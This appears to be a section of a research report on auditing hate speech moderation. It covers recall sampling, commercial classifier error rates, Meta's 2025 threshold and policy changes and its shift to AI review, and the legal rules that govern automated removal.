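To measure recall, auditors need a random sample of everything that users posted, including posts the platform later removed. They label the sample without knowing which posts were removed, then check what share of the hateful posts the platform removed.

If 0.5% of posts are hateful, finding 200 hateful posts requires labelling about 200 / 0.005 = 40,000 posts, most of which are not hateful. If the platform had removed 160 of the 200, recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%.

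*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* assumes that three people read each post, at 100 posts an hour and $20 an hour for English. At those rates, 40,000 posts would take 1,200 hours and cost $24,000. A large platform can easily afford that once, but it needs a separate sample for each language and has to repeat the work as posts change. The cost also rises when hate speech is rarer. Under Twitter's own rule, 0.19% of English tweets and 0.11% of Portuguese tweets were hateful, so finding 200 hateful tweets would mean reading about 105,000 tweets in English or 182,000 in Portuguese.

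For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 20,000 random tweets for each language or country and found 430 hateful ones in India but only 31 in Kenya. Recall estimates are less precise with so few examples. If a classifier caught 25 of those 31, its true recall could plausibly be from about 64% to 91%.

Tests on easier samples overstate how well classifiers detect hate speech on real platforms. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. It averaged 87.2% on test sentences written to check specific abilities, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on HateDay's random tweets. The classifiers were especially likely to miss hatred aimed at political groups or at people because of their gender. Research datasets contain relatively little political hate, so testing on them leaves much of this problem undetected.

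### Sampling by risk without biasing the result

Pinterest already uses the earlier method of sampling some posts at a higher rate and then correcting for it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the company runs every day for several of its policies. The chance of sampling a post is proportional to

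views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small number that gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. Suppose ε is 0.01 and two posts have equal views. One has a score of 0.89 and the other, an "umbrellas" post from the earlier example, has a score of 0.02. The system is 30 times as likely to pick the first (0.90 compared with 0.03). When it calculates prevalence, it therefore gives the "umbrellas" post 30 times as much weight.

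This way, the estimate doesn't depend on the risk scores being right. But a single violation with a very low score can make the estimate jump, so Dobi and colleagues send the most influential cases to experts when it changes suddenly.

Pinterest uses a large language model to label the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as having people do it. The labels need to be extremely accurate. If θ is the true prevalence, r is the labeller's recall and f is the share of innocent content it wrongly labels as violating, then

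measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If θ is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is only 0.1%, measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. If the auditors know r and f, they can recover θ by subtracting f from the measured prevalence and dividing the result by r − f.

The same problem affects recall. In the report's first example, a platform removed 4,000 of 5,000 hateful posts and left up 985,050 innocent ones. If auditors wrongly labeled 0.1% of those innocent posts hateful, they would count about 985 extra misses, and recall would appear to be 67% instead of 80%.

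For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the lead researcher rechecked every tweet that at least one of the three annotators had called hateful. This reduces the number of tweets wrongly labeled hateful, but it can't catch hateful tweets that all three annotators missed. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

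### One day on Twitter, five months later

HateDay tested public classifiers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* examined Twitter's own moderation, using tweets from the same day. Annotators applied Twitter's rule on hateful conduct to 540,000 tweets in eight languages and four countries. In February 2023, the researchers checked which tweets were still available.

The random samples for the eight languages contained 706 hateful tweets, of which 144 were no longer online. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 61 of them. The other 83 had disappeared individually, and the data do not show whether Twitter or the author deleted them. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets.

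A comparison with other tweets suggests that little of this was due to the rule on hate. Hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than non-hateful ones (confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6). Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted hateful tweets and 8.2% of the others. By contrast, 56% of scams and 50% of tweets with adult content were gone, so Twitter was apparently able to remove a lot of material when it made that a priority.

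Tweets with violent hate were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, though there were only 60 of the violent ones. The researchers also looked for signs that Twitter had demoted the worst tweets instead of removing them. They had no view counts, but tweets with violent hate did not get less early engagement than comparable tweets.

These results cover the text of tweets from a single day, and Twitter changed owners during the five months. They also leave out anything Twitter removed in the ten minutes or so before the researchers collected the tweets. A search for severe hate speech in that period found obvious violations still up, so immediate removal was probably uncommon.

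The researchers blame a shortage of reviewers more than the technology. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 found most hateful tweets only by also flagging far too many others. But half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest, so reviewers could find them by starting with the highest scores. In a simulation, the number of moderators Twitter reported would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. This assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears, which would be difficult in practice.

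### Reporting posts and waiting

Advocacy groups often test platforms by reporting hateful posts and checking whether they come down. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* describes a World Jewish Congress study in the European Union that also followed posts nobody had flagged. About 19% of the flagged posts came down, compared with about 18% of the others. Israel National News' *WJC study* (2026) concludes that reporting made "virtually no difference".

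The comparison group makes this test more useful than most. Without it, we might credit user reports with the whole 19%.

Results also vary by platform. The group StopAntisemitism tracked 324 posts and 49 accounts, and TikTok acted on 48% of posts, more than Instagram or X, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Beats Instagram and X at Removing Reported Antisemitic Content* (2026). The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026) found that X applied its own policies inconsistently to anti-Muslim posts.

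These figures don't measure the platform's recall, because testers can report only posts that software hasn't already removed. Suppose a platform automatically removes 4,000 of 5,000 hateful posts and users report the other 1,000. If it then removes 19% of the reported posts, 81% of them stay up, even though the platform has removed about 84% of the hateful posts overall. The groups also choose which posts to test and decide which ones count as hateful. Their tests are still good evidence of how platforms treat people who report abuse.

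### Commercial moderation services

Smaller platforms often buy their classifiers from commercial services. Researchers can send these services any text, so they can measure both kinds of error on the same posts. *Lost in Moderation*, the 2025 audit, tested five such services on several labelled datasets. The table gives the results for four of them on Civil Comments, which contains mostly explicit abuse, and ToxiGen, which contains mostly implicit hate.

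| Service | Harmless flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful missed, Civil Comments | Harmless flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged more than a third of the harmless statements and missed more than a third of the hateful ones. Of the 400 statements about Jewish people, half were harmless, but the service flagged 385.

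Perspective's results partly reflect the choice of threshold. It missed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, but it scored a hateful statement above a harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements.

These error rates are probably lower than they would be on a live platform. In the overall tests on these two datasets, the researchers used only texts on which all annotators had agreed, which left out disputed posts. Half of the texts were hateful, and with that balance, about 92% of Amazon's flags on Civil Comments would be correct. If the same error rates held for a million posts of which 0.5% were hateful, Amazon would flag 4,595 hateful posts and 74,625 innocent ones, and only 6% of its flags would be correct. The tests date from 2024, and the companies may have improved their services since.

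### Removing too much and too little

Evidence that a platform wrongly removes many posts and evidence that it misses most hate speech can both be right, because the first is about the share of removed posts that were innocent and the second is about the share of hateful posts that stay up. Suppose 5,000 of a million posts are hateful, and a platform removes 5% of the hateful posts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. It removes 250 hateful posts and 995 innocent ones, so about 80% of its removals are wrong, while 95% of the hateful posts are still up.

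Whether wrongful removals or missed hate speech is the larger problem depends on how many mistakes of each kind a platform makes and how much harm each mistake does, so subtracting one percentage from the other can't settle it.

Error counts also depend on how hate speech is defined. HateDay classed 1.0% of German tweets as hateful, but *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found only 0.25% on the same day. Much of the difference is political hate, which Twitter's rule did not cover. In 100,000 German tweets, that would be about 1,000 hateful tweets by HateDay's definition and 250 by Twitter's. Suppose the platform removes exactly those 250, and a court would find 25 of them illegal. The platform has made no errors by its own rule, but it has missed about 750 hateful tweets by HateDay's definition and removed 225 tweets that were legal.

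| Standard | Tweets that break it | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| HateDay's definition | 1,000 | The platform missed 75% of hate speech |
| Twitter's rule | 250 | The platform made no mistakes |
| Criminal law (invented figure) | 25 | 90% of the removed tweets were legal |

The platform followed its own rule perfectly, but a researcher could easily take the first and last rows as proof that it both removed too much and missed too much. The rule may be too strict or too lenient, but that would not mean the classifier makes mistakes.

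Two studies of the same platform may apply different rules if they took place at different times. Karg's site *Would it stay up?* has collected 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules since 2022. An AI model applies each version to the same statements, and some verdicts change when the wording of the rules changes. The site tests only the written rules, not what platforms remove.

Figures from one platform are also a poor substitute for measurements on another. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* uses Facebook's 5% to estimate how much moderation achieves on X in Nigeria. In the Twitter audit's Nigerian sample, 4 of 51 hateful tweets were gone, one because Twitter had suspended the account. It is unclear who deleted the other three, so Twitter could have removed anywhere from 2% to 8% of the hateful tweets, and even that range is very uncertain with so small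 a sample.

To compare wrongful removals and missed hate speech fairly, researchers would start with one random sample of posts. Annotators would label each post under the platform's current rule and, separately, under national law. The researchers would then record whether each post was still up, who had removed or demoted it, and why. Outsiders with access to the posts can do most of this, but only the platform can tell them who removed or demoted a post and why.

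## What happened when Meta demanded more confidence before removal

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts, comments and other items a day from Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals, excluding those made during large spam attacks, may have been mistakes. In January 2025 it announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, partly by requiring more confidence before it removed anything. Its figures since then are the largest public test of requiring more confidence before removal.

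Meta's experience tests only part of selective classification, because the company did not promise to send every doubtful post to a person. It now relies more on user reports for less severe violations. A hateful post that falls just short of the new threshold can therefore stay up without anyone at Meta looking at it. In 2021 the company might have shown such a post to fewer people.

### Six changes in the same months

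Meta changed several other things at about the same time, and most of them would reduce removals even if no threshold had moved.

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Higher thresholds, and sometimes several layers of review before removal | Fewer wrongful removals, more misses |
| Switching off automated systems that made too many mistakes | The same, and the systems' correct removals stop too |
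| Extra signals for other classifiers | Fewer mistakes, possibly of both kinds |
| Waiting for user reports on less severe violations | Fewer removals, lower proactive rate |
| Looser rules on hateful conduct | Fewer removals, and fewer posts that count as violations |
| Recommending more political content | More comments on politicians' pages, including abusive ones |

Only the extra signals make the classifiers better. The other changes to enforcement trade wrongful removals against missed violations, and the looser rules change what counts as an error.

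The new rules allow some posts attacking immigrants and LGBTQ people, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes. An Australian royal commission on antisemitism examined internal Meta documents that list "gay people are sinners" and "immigrants are criminals" as permitted statements, according to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*. Meta's director of content policy, Benjamin Good, told the commission in July 2026 that the company wanted users to be able to debate immigration, gender and sexuality. Removing "immigrants are criminals" would now be a mistake under Meta's own rules, although its 2024 rules may have required removal.

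### Fewer removals, fewer mistakes

Facebook removed 31.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2021, up from 25.2 million in the first, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021). In the first quarter of 2025, it took action on 3.4 million, which Engadget describes as the lowest figure since 2018. GCN reports that removals of hateful content across Meta's platforms fell by 79% after the January changes.

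Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. By the summer they had fallen by more than 75% "on a weekly basis", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Engadget points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first figure.

A company can achieve reductions like these without making its decisions any more accurate. Here is an invented example:

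| | Removals | Precision | Wrongful removals | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 million | 80% | 2 million | 8 million |
| Half as many removals, same precision | 5 million | 80% | 1 million | 4 million |
| A quarter as many removals, same precision | 2.5 million | 80% | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Half as many removals, better precision | 5 million | 90% | 500,000 | 4.5 million |

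Mistakes fall by 75% in both of the last two rows, but in the last one the platform still removes more than twice as much rule-breaking content as in the row above. Social Media Today likewise says of Meta's results that less enforcement inevitably brings fewer mistakes. Fewer wrongful removals are still good for the people who would have lost their posts, but we can't tell from a count of mistakes whether Meta got better at recognising hate speech.

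Avoided mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the 79% fall in hate speech removals. Suppose Meta used to make 1,000 such removals and 20% were wrong, the upper end of its own estimate. After the fall, it would make 210. Even if all 210 were right, Meta would be making 590 fewer removals that were correct under the old rules. Its estimate covered all policies, and the error rate for hate speech may have been higher. But even if half of the 1,000 removals were wrong, there would be at least 290 fewer correct ones. Part of that drop comes from posts that Meta now permits, and part could come from people posting less hate speech, though nothing suggests that they did. The rest comes from posts that still break the rules but that Meta no longer removes.

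User reports have not made up for the drop in automatic removals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, used Meta's transparency reports to compare the six months before and after the change. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026), automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every extra report had led to a removal, they would have replaced only 500,000 of the 17.8 million lost automatic removals.

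The proactive rate, which doesn't count hate speech that Meta missed, changed much less than the number of removals. Social Media Today reports that proactive detection of hateful conduct fell 7% in the first quarter of 2025.

Appeals and restored posts also fell that quarter across a range of policies. Meta presents this alongside its reduction in mistakes, but people can appeal only if the platform has acted against them, so fewer removals would tend to reduce appeals even if accuracy stayed the same. A fall in the share of removals that Meta later reversed would be better evidence of improved accuracy, though that share would still depend on who chose to appeal.

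### How Meta measures its precision

In December 2025 Meta published its first worldwide precision figures. Precision in the third quarter was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026).

Meta's *Precision* (2025) and Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explain the calculation:

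1. Meta draws samples of the content it has acted on, in several languages.
2. People label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree.
3. Meta calculates precision from these labels, with a 95% confidence range.
4. To count wrongful removals, Meta measures precision separately for each type of violation and multiplies the share of mistakes by the number of removals of that type. It then adds up the results. If a type has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader group.

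Unlike a count of successful appeals, this includes people who never complained, but Meta's own labellers still decide what counts as a mistake.

The improvement since 2024 may be small. The 2024 estimate of one or two mistakes in ten removals means a precision of 80% to 90%, and by late 2025 about one removal in ten was still wrong. Precision may therefore have risen by ten points or hardly at all. The figures also cover different sets of actions, since the 2024 estimate excluded large spam attacks and the newer measure covers "the majority of enforcement actions".

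The new figures also provide little information about hate speech. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Precision was above 90%, so 36.5 million mistakes imply at least 365 million removals on Facebook. Most were probably spam, which Meta removes by the hundreds of millions each quarter.

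If hateful conduct still accounted for about 3.4 million, it made up less than 1% of the total. If Meta was wrong about half of those and right about 90.4% of everything else, its overall precision would be 90.0%. A platform could therefore be wrong about hate speech nearly half the time with little effect on its published precision.

Meta could publish a separate precision figure for hateful conduct, since its method already measures precision by type of violation where there are enough samples. The hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has entries for prevalence, content acted on, proactive rate, appeals and restorations, but none for precision.

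Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That limit is very loose, and a platform that removed almost nothing would easily meet it. Users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million, nearly four times the number of mistakes Meta counted.

Ordinary software bugs can also cause mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, says that a bug increased false positives by over 100% for "a very brief period". Meta does not say how long the period lasted or describe the bug. At the third quarter's rate, Facebook made about 2.8 million wrongful removals a week, so a week at double that rate would have added 2.8 million more. A high threshold offers little protection if the software that applies it is broken, which is a reason to sample removals continuously.

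### Why stable prevalence is hard to interpret

Meta's main evidence that it has not let more hate speech through is that prevalence has stayed stable. Each of its reports since the change, up to the one for the first half of 2026, has listed the types of violation whose prevalence moved noticeably, and none has listed hateful conduct. This evidence has some weight, because if the higher thresholds had left up a great deal of widely seen hate speech, we would expect prevalence to rise.

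But SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, objects that the January changes also affected how Meta assesses hate speech, so stable figures probably don't reflect what is on its platforms. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 views are of hate speech under the old rules, and the new rules permit the content that accounts for a fifth of those views. Measured prevalence should then fall to 4 in 10,000. If it stays at 5, views of content that counts as hate speech under the new rules have risen by a quarter, even though the published figure hasn't changed.

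The measurement has changed in other ways too. In late 2025, Meta attributed several apparent changes in the prevalence of other violations to new training and workflows that had altered how reviewers labelled the samples. In March 2026, it said that later reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. If the AI that detects hate speech and the AI that helps measure it both fail to recognise "Too many umbrellas on our street" as hate speech, the post is not removed and is not counted as missed hate speech.

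The effect of Meta's caution is clearer for violent and graphic content, where the company itself accepts that reducing wrongful removals let more violating content through. The prevalence of this content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025, and had reached 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed part of the first rise, and another rise in the second quarter of 2025, to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It attributed the most recent increase to real-world events.

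### Abuse of members of Congress

CCDH's main study, published in June 2026, covers nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress, half from each party. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to find abuse in the six months before and after the policy change. Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the figures in the last two columns below are divided by that total.

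| Type of comment | Before | After | Before, per 10,000 | After, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Targeted hate more than quadrupled, but its share of all comments rose by about 70%. Harassment did not rise as a share of comments. Much of the increase therefore came from growth in the total number of comments, and Meta's decision to recommend more political content may have produced many of the extra ones. The raw numbers matter more to a politician reading the replies, who sees the additional hateful comments however many other comments there are.

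Ynetnews reports that the researchers checked the models' findings by hand and found them about 79% accurate. That figure probably describes a sample rich in flagged comments, so perhaps a fifth of the flags were wrong. It can't be the accuracy over all the comments, because the models flagged only about 1% of them and would have had to miss more than a million abusive ones. Wrong flags would affect both periods, and would explain the rise only if the models became more error-prone as the conversation changed.

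The study does not isolate the effect of the thresholds because it had no comparison group of similar pages where the old policy continued. A new president took office less than two weeks after the announcement, and anger at politicians might have grown under any moderation policy.

Meta told WIRED that, in its own data, the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be right, because 30,000 comments are far too few to affect an average over all of Facebook. Many of the comments that CCDH highlighted reportedly disappeared shortly before it published. If Meta removed them, it accepted that they broke even the looser rules.

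Other evidence is consistent with this but weaker. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, studied 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress and found a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic harassment, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). The comments began on 1 January 2025, so only about a week of them came before the announcement. In a survey described in 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy*, 66% of respondents had witnessed attacks on people over a protected characteristic, but this figure doesn't show how much users' exposure to such attacks changed.

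Individual cases can at least show that Meta misses hate speech under its current rules. In one case, Meta had chosen to leave up a deepfake. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, ordered its removal in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) because it contained hate speech against refugees.

Outside researchers could settle part of the dispute by randomly sampling comments from before and after January 2025 and labelling all of them under both the old and the new rules. That would separate the effect of the looser rules from any change in what people post and see. To measure the effect of the thresholds, Meta would have to keep the old thresholds for a random share of posts and compare the results, or at least disclose when and in which countries it changed each threshold.

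### Language models take over review

By early 2025, Meta was using large language models to remove posts from reviewers' queues when the models were "highly confident" that a post broke no rule. In the cost model, this automates decisions on posts below the review band. The only new mistakes it can cause are misses, and it gives reviewers more time for posts that might be wrongly removed.

In March 2026 the company went much further, announcing that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across content enforcement and rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its moderators (Meta, 2026). It promised to use each system only after that system had consistently done better than existing methods. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and Meta says they can adapt to slang and code words.

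That would help with several problems in hate speech moderation, but the published tests cover other kinds of content. In one, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In another, it stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Scams and solicitation usually have a purpose that a model can recognise from the text or the account. A reclaimed slur may be hateful from one speaker and friendly from another, so these results are weak evidence of how well AI would moderate hate speech.

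The timetable then seems to have shortened. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that AI was handling half of Meta's review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the target of more than 90% applies to specific content formats. The target is for review work, which doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of reviewers will lose their jobs. Meta had also cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, as The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports.

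In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a "mess" (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said the AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee looking for help found that whole teams no longer existed. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

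Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. If those results hold on live posts, the new systems would reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations, which changing the threshold cannot do. But the gain is modest. If human reviewers are wrong about 10% of the time, the AI would be wrong about 8.7% of the time.

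An average over all policies could also hide worse results on hate speech. Suppose hate speech accounts for 5% of the mistakes people make. If the AI made 50% more mistakes than people on hate speech and 16% fewer on everything else, it would still make about 13% fewer mistakes overall.

The employees' accounts have the opposite weakness, because people who handle complaints see the failures and not the posts that AI judged correctly. The employees also gave no error rate. Their description of non-English posts fits the tests in Arabic and Hindi by Sabadin and colleagues, though those tests used much smaller models. Meta's precision figures show no decline, but they stop at the end of June, before the second half of the push towards 90%.

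### What is left for people to decide

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people will write the rules, train and monitor the models, and handle "the most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions", such as reports to the police and final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts. It makes sense for people to handle these cases because a mistake would do a lot of harm, but they are not necessarily the cases where the AI is unsure.

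The difference matters more as human review shrinks, because the few reviewers who remain will correct more mistakes if they see the posts the AI is least certain about.

Many of the posts that people reviewed in the past reached them because older software could not decide. Automating 90% of review therefore probably means automating decisions on a large share of the doubtful posts. That could be an improvement if the new models are better than people at judging those posts, but Meta has not published a comparison for them, or a confidence level below which a person must review a post.

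The removal of a joke or reclaimed slur is unlikely to count as a high-stakes case, so the user's main protection is an appeal. In response to the January 2025 changes, EFF argued that using less automation would solve some of Meta's problems if appeals worked, but that the company also had to invest in qualified moderators around the world. It noted that Facebook had two moderators who spoke Burmese in 2015, when hatred of the Rohingya was spreading in Myanmar. The new systems can act in far more languages than the old ones, so Meta needs people who read those languages to check samples of the decisions, even if AI makes nearly all of them.

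## Legal duties, explanations and appeals

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, doesn't let companies leave appeals entirely to AI. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on users' complaints. The act doesn't require a person to look at a post before software removes it, so the compulsory human check comes after removal and only for people who complain. A review band puts a human check before removal. Other laws affect how many doubtful posts companies remove.

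### The human rights test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which most countries have ratified, protects free expression but allows states to restrict it if the restriction meets these conditions:

- Legality: a published rule is clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- Legitimate aim: the rule protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
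- Necessity and proportionality: no milder measure would achieve the aim, and the harm to speech is not excessive compared with the benefit.

The Covenant also requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, but the prohibition itself must pass the test.

The Covenant binds governments, not companies. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should also respect human rights, but these principles are not legally binding. The European Center for Nonprofit Law (ECNL, 2025) argues that AI companies, regulators and civil society can use these rights as a common baseline for judging automated moderation.

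The test can apply to a threshold as well as a written rule. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its software needed to remove hate speech and some other violations from Israel and Gaza. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the software then missed fewer violations, but the change also led to "drastic removal of non-violating content". Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) reports that Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital rights group, said the threshold for Arabic content fell from 85% to 25%.

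If those scores were true probabilities and no reviewers were available, then by the earlier cost formula, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.25 meant going from treating a wrongful removal as 5.7 times as bad as a miss to treating a miss as three times as bad as a wrongful removal. Three in four posts that scored exactly 0.25 would not break the rules. Incitement is more dangerous during a war, which is a reason to give misses more weight. But reports from the war zone also matter more then, so wrongful removals should get more weight too. A company that makes such a change should be able to explain why a smaller change, or a warning screen, would not have been enough.

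### What a classifier can observe

In 2012, experts brought together by the UN human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which sets a high threshold for treating speech as criminal incitement. It lists six factors:

| Factor | What software can observe | What usually needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Social and political context | News events, sudden changes in the use of a word | Whether tension between groups makes the words dangerous |
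| Speaker | Follower count, public office | The speaker's authority over this audience |
| Intent | Quotation marks, earlier posts | Whether the speaker wants to incite or to condemn |
| Content and form | The words, images and style | Irony, local references, new codes |
| Reach | Views, shares, audience size | Very little |
| Likelihood of harm, and how soon | A named target, place or time | Whether anyone is likely to act |

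Software can measure a post's reach better than any person could, but it has at best clues about the other factors. Most of the classifiers in earlier sections received only the text, so their scores mainly reflect content and form. A score of 0.95 may be a good estimate of the probability that annotators would call a post hateful, yet be little help in judging whether the post is likely to cause violence.

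The Oversight Board describes a Polish post that combined a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with text about curtains that hang themselves. The post's author admitted to being transphobic in their profile. Meta's automated systems did not detect the call for suicide. Most of the words were harmless by themselves, so a person had to consider the picture, text and profile together to understand the threat.

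A platform doesn't have to meet the Rabat threshold before it removes a post, because losing a post is much milder than a criminal conviction. The Rabat factors are still useful for deciding which posts human reviewers should see first. A borderline post by a politician with a million followers, published during a riot, should go to a reviewer well before the same words from an account with ten followers.

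### Deadlines and fines

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large platforms to remove manifestly illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal content within seven days. It took effect in 2017, and the DSA largely replaced it in 2024. Critics argued that it would cause over-blocking, since it punished companies for leaving illegal posts up but not for removing legal ones. Its defenders replied that the fines were for systematic failures, not single mistakes. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter did not simply delete whatever people reported, since each rejected well over half of its NetzDG complaints in the first half of 2018.

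Those rejections don't settle the debate, because platforms often checked a reported post against their own rules first and could also tighten those rules to avoid legal trouble. Studies of deleted lawful comments can't settle it either, because they couldn't identify who had deleted the comments.

In the earlier cost example, the platform still sent doubtful posts to reviewers when fines rose, but a deadline can prevent this. Suppose 2,000 posts, each with a 0.5 probability of being illegal, arrive in a day and reviewers can handle only 1,500 in time. The platform has to decide the other 500 without review. Because the fines have lowered its single threshold to 0.33, it removes all 500, about 250 of which are legal.

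The French Constitutional Council objected to this kind of incentive in June 2020, when it struck down the main part of a law on online hate. The law would have required platforms to remove manifestly illegal hate speech within 24 hours of a report. The Council noted that no judge would be involved, that companies might have to assess many reports at once, that legality can depend on context, and that a company could be punished for its first failure. It concluded that the law would encourage platforms to remove reported content whether or not it was manifestly illegal. Confidence scores would not have solved this problem, because the law left little time for a person to check uncertain cases.

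### Filters and lawful content

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a copyright law that in practice requires large platforms to filter uploads. Poland argued that the filters would block lawful speech. The court upheld the law, but only because of its safeguards. It held that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that platforms could not be required to block content if they would have to assess independently whether it was unlawful.

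The ruling concerns filtering required by law and doesn't stop platforms from filtering hate speech under their own rules. Its reasoning rests on the general right to free expression, so it should also limit any EU law that required hate speech filters. Such a law would probably be harder to defend than the copyright one. A copyright owner can supply a song for software to compare with uploads, but there is no reference file for a new ethnic insult, so the classifier would have to make the sort of assessment that the court said platforms could not be required to make.

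Under an earlier ruling, *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a court can order a platform to remove copies of a post the court has found illegal, and versions with essentially the same message, if finding them needs no independent assessment by the platform. Software may have to do this, but the task is much narrower than detecting hate speech in general.

Even when software matches an image with certainty, removing it can be wrong, because matching doesn't check whether the original image was banned by mistake. A reviewer at Meta wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed copies across the platform. The Oversight Board found that 215 users had appealed and 98% of them had won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

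### Britain and the United States

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to act on illegal content. A platform must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the speaker's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. It must use all the relevant information reasonably available to it. Under the Act, what information is reasonably available may depend on the company's size and on whether people or software make the judgement.

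This standard is lower than proof in a criminal trial, so platforms will sometimes treat lawful posts as illegal. But it demands more than a classifier score above 0.5. Stirring up hatred over religion or sexual orientation requires threatening words and intention, and a classifier that sees only a short text gives weak grounds for inferring intention. A platform could reasonably use the classifier's score to find such posts and then have a person read the conversation around them.

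In the United States, the Constitution protects most hate speech from government punishment and gives platforms considerable freedom to remove it. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting what large platforms could take down. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed such as Facebook's are expression protected by the First Amendment. A user therefore has little chance of using the First Amendment to challenge a platform's removal of a permitted post.

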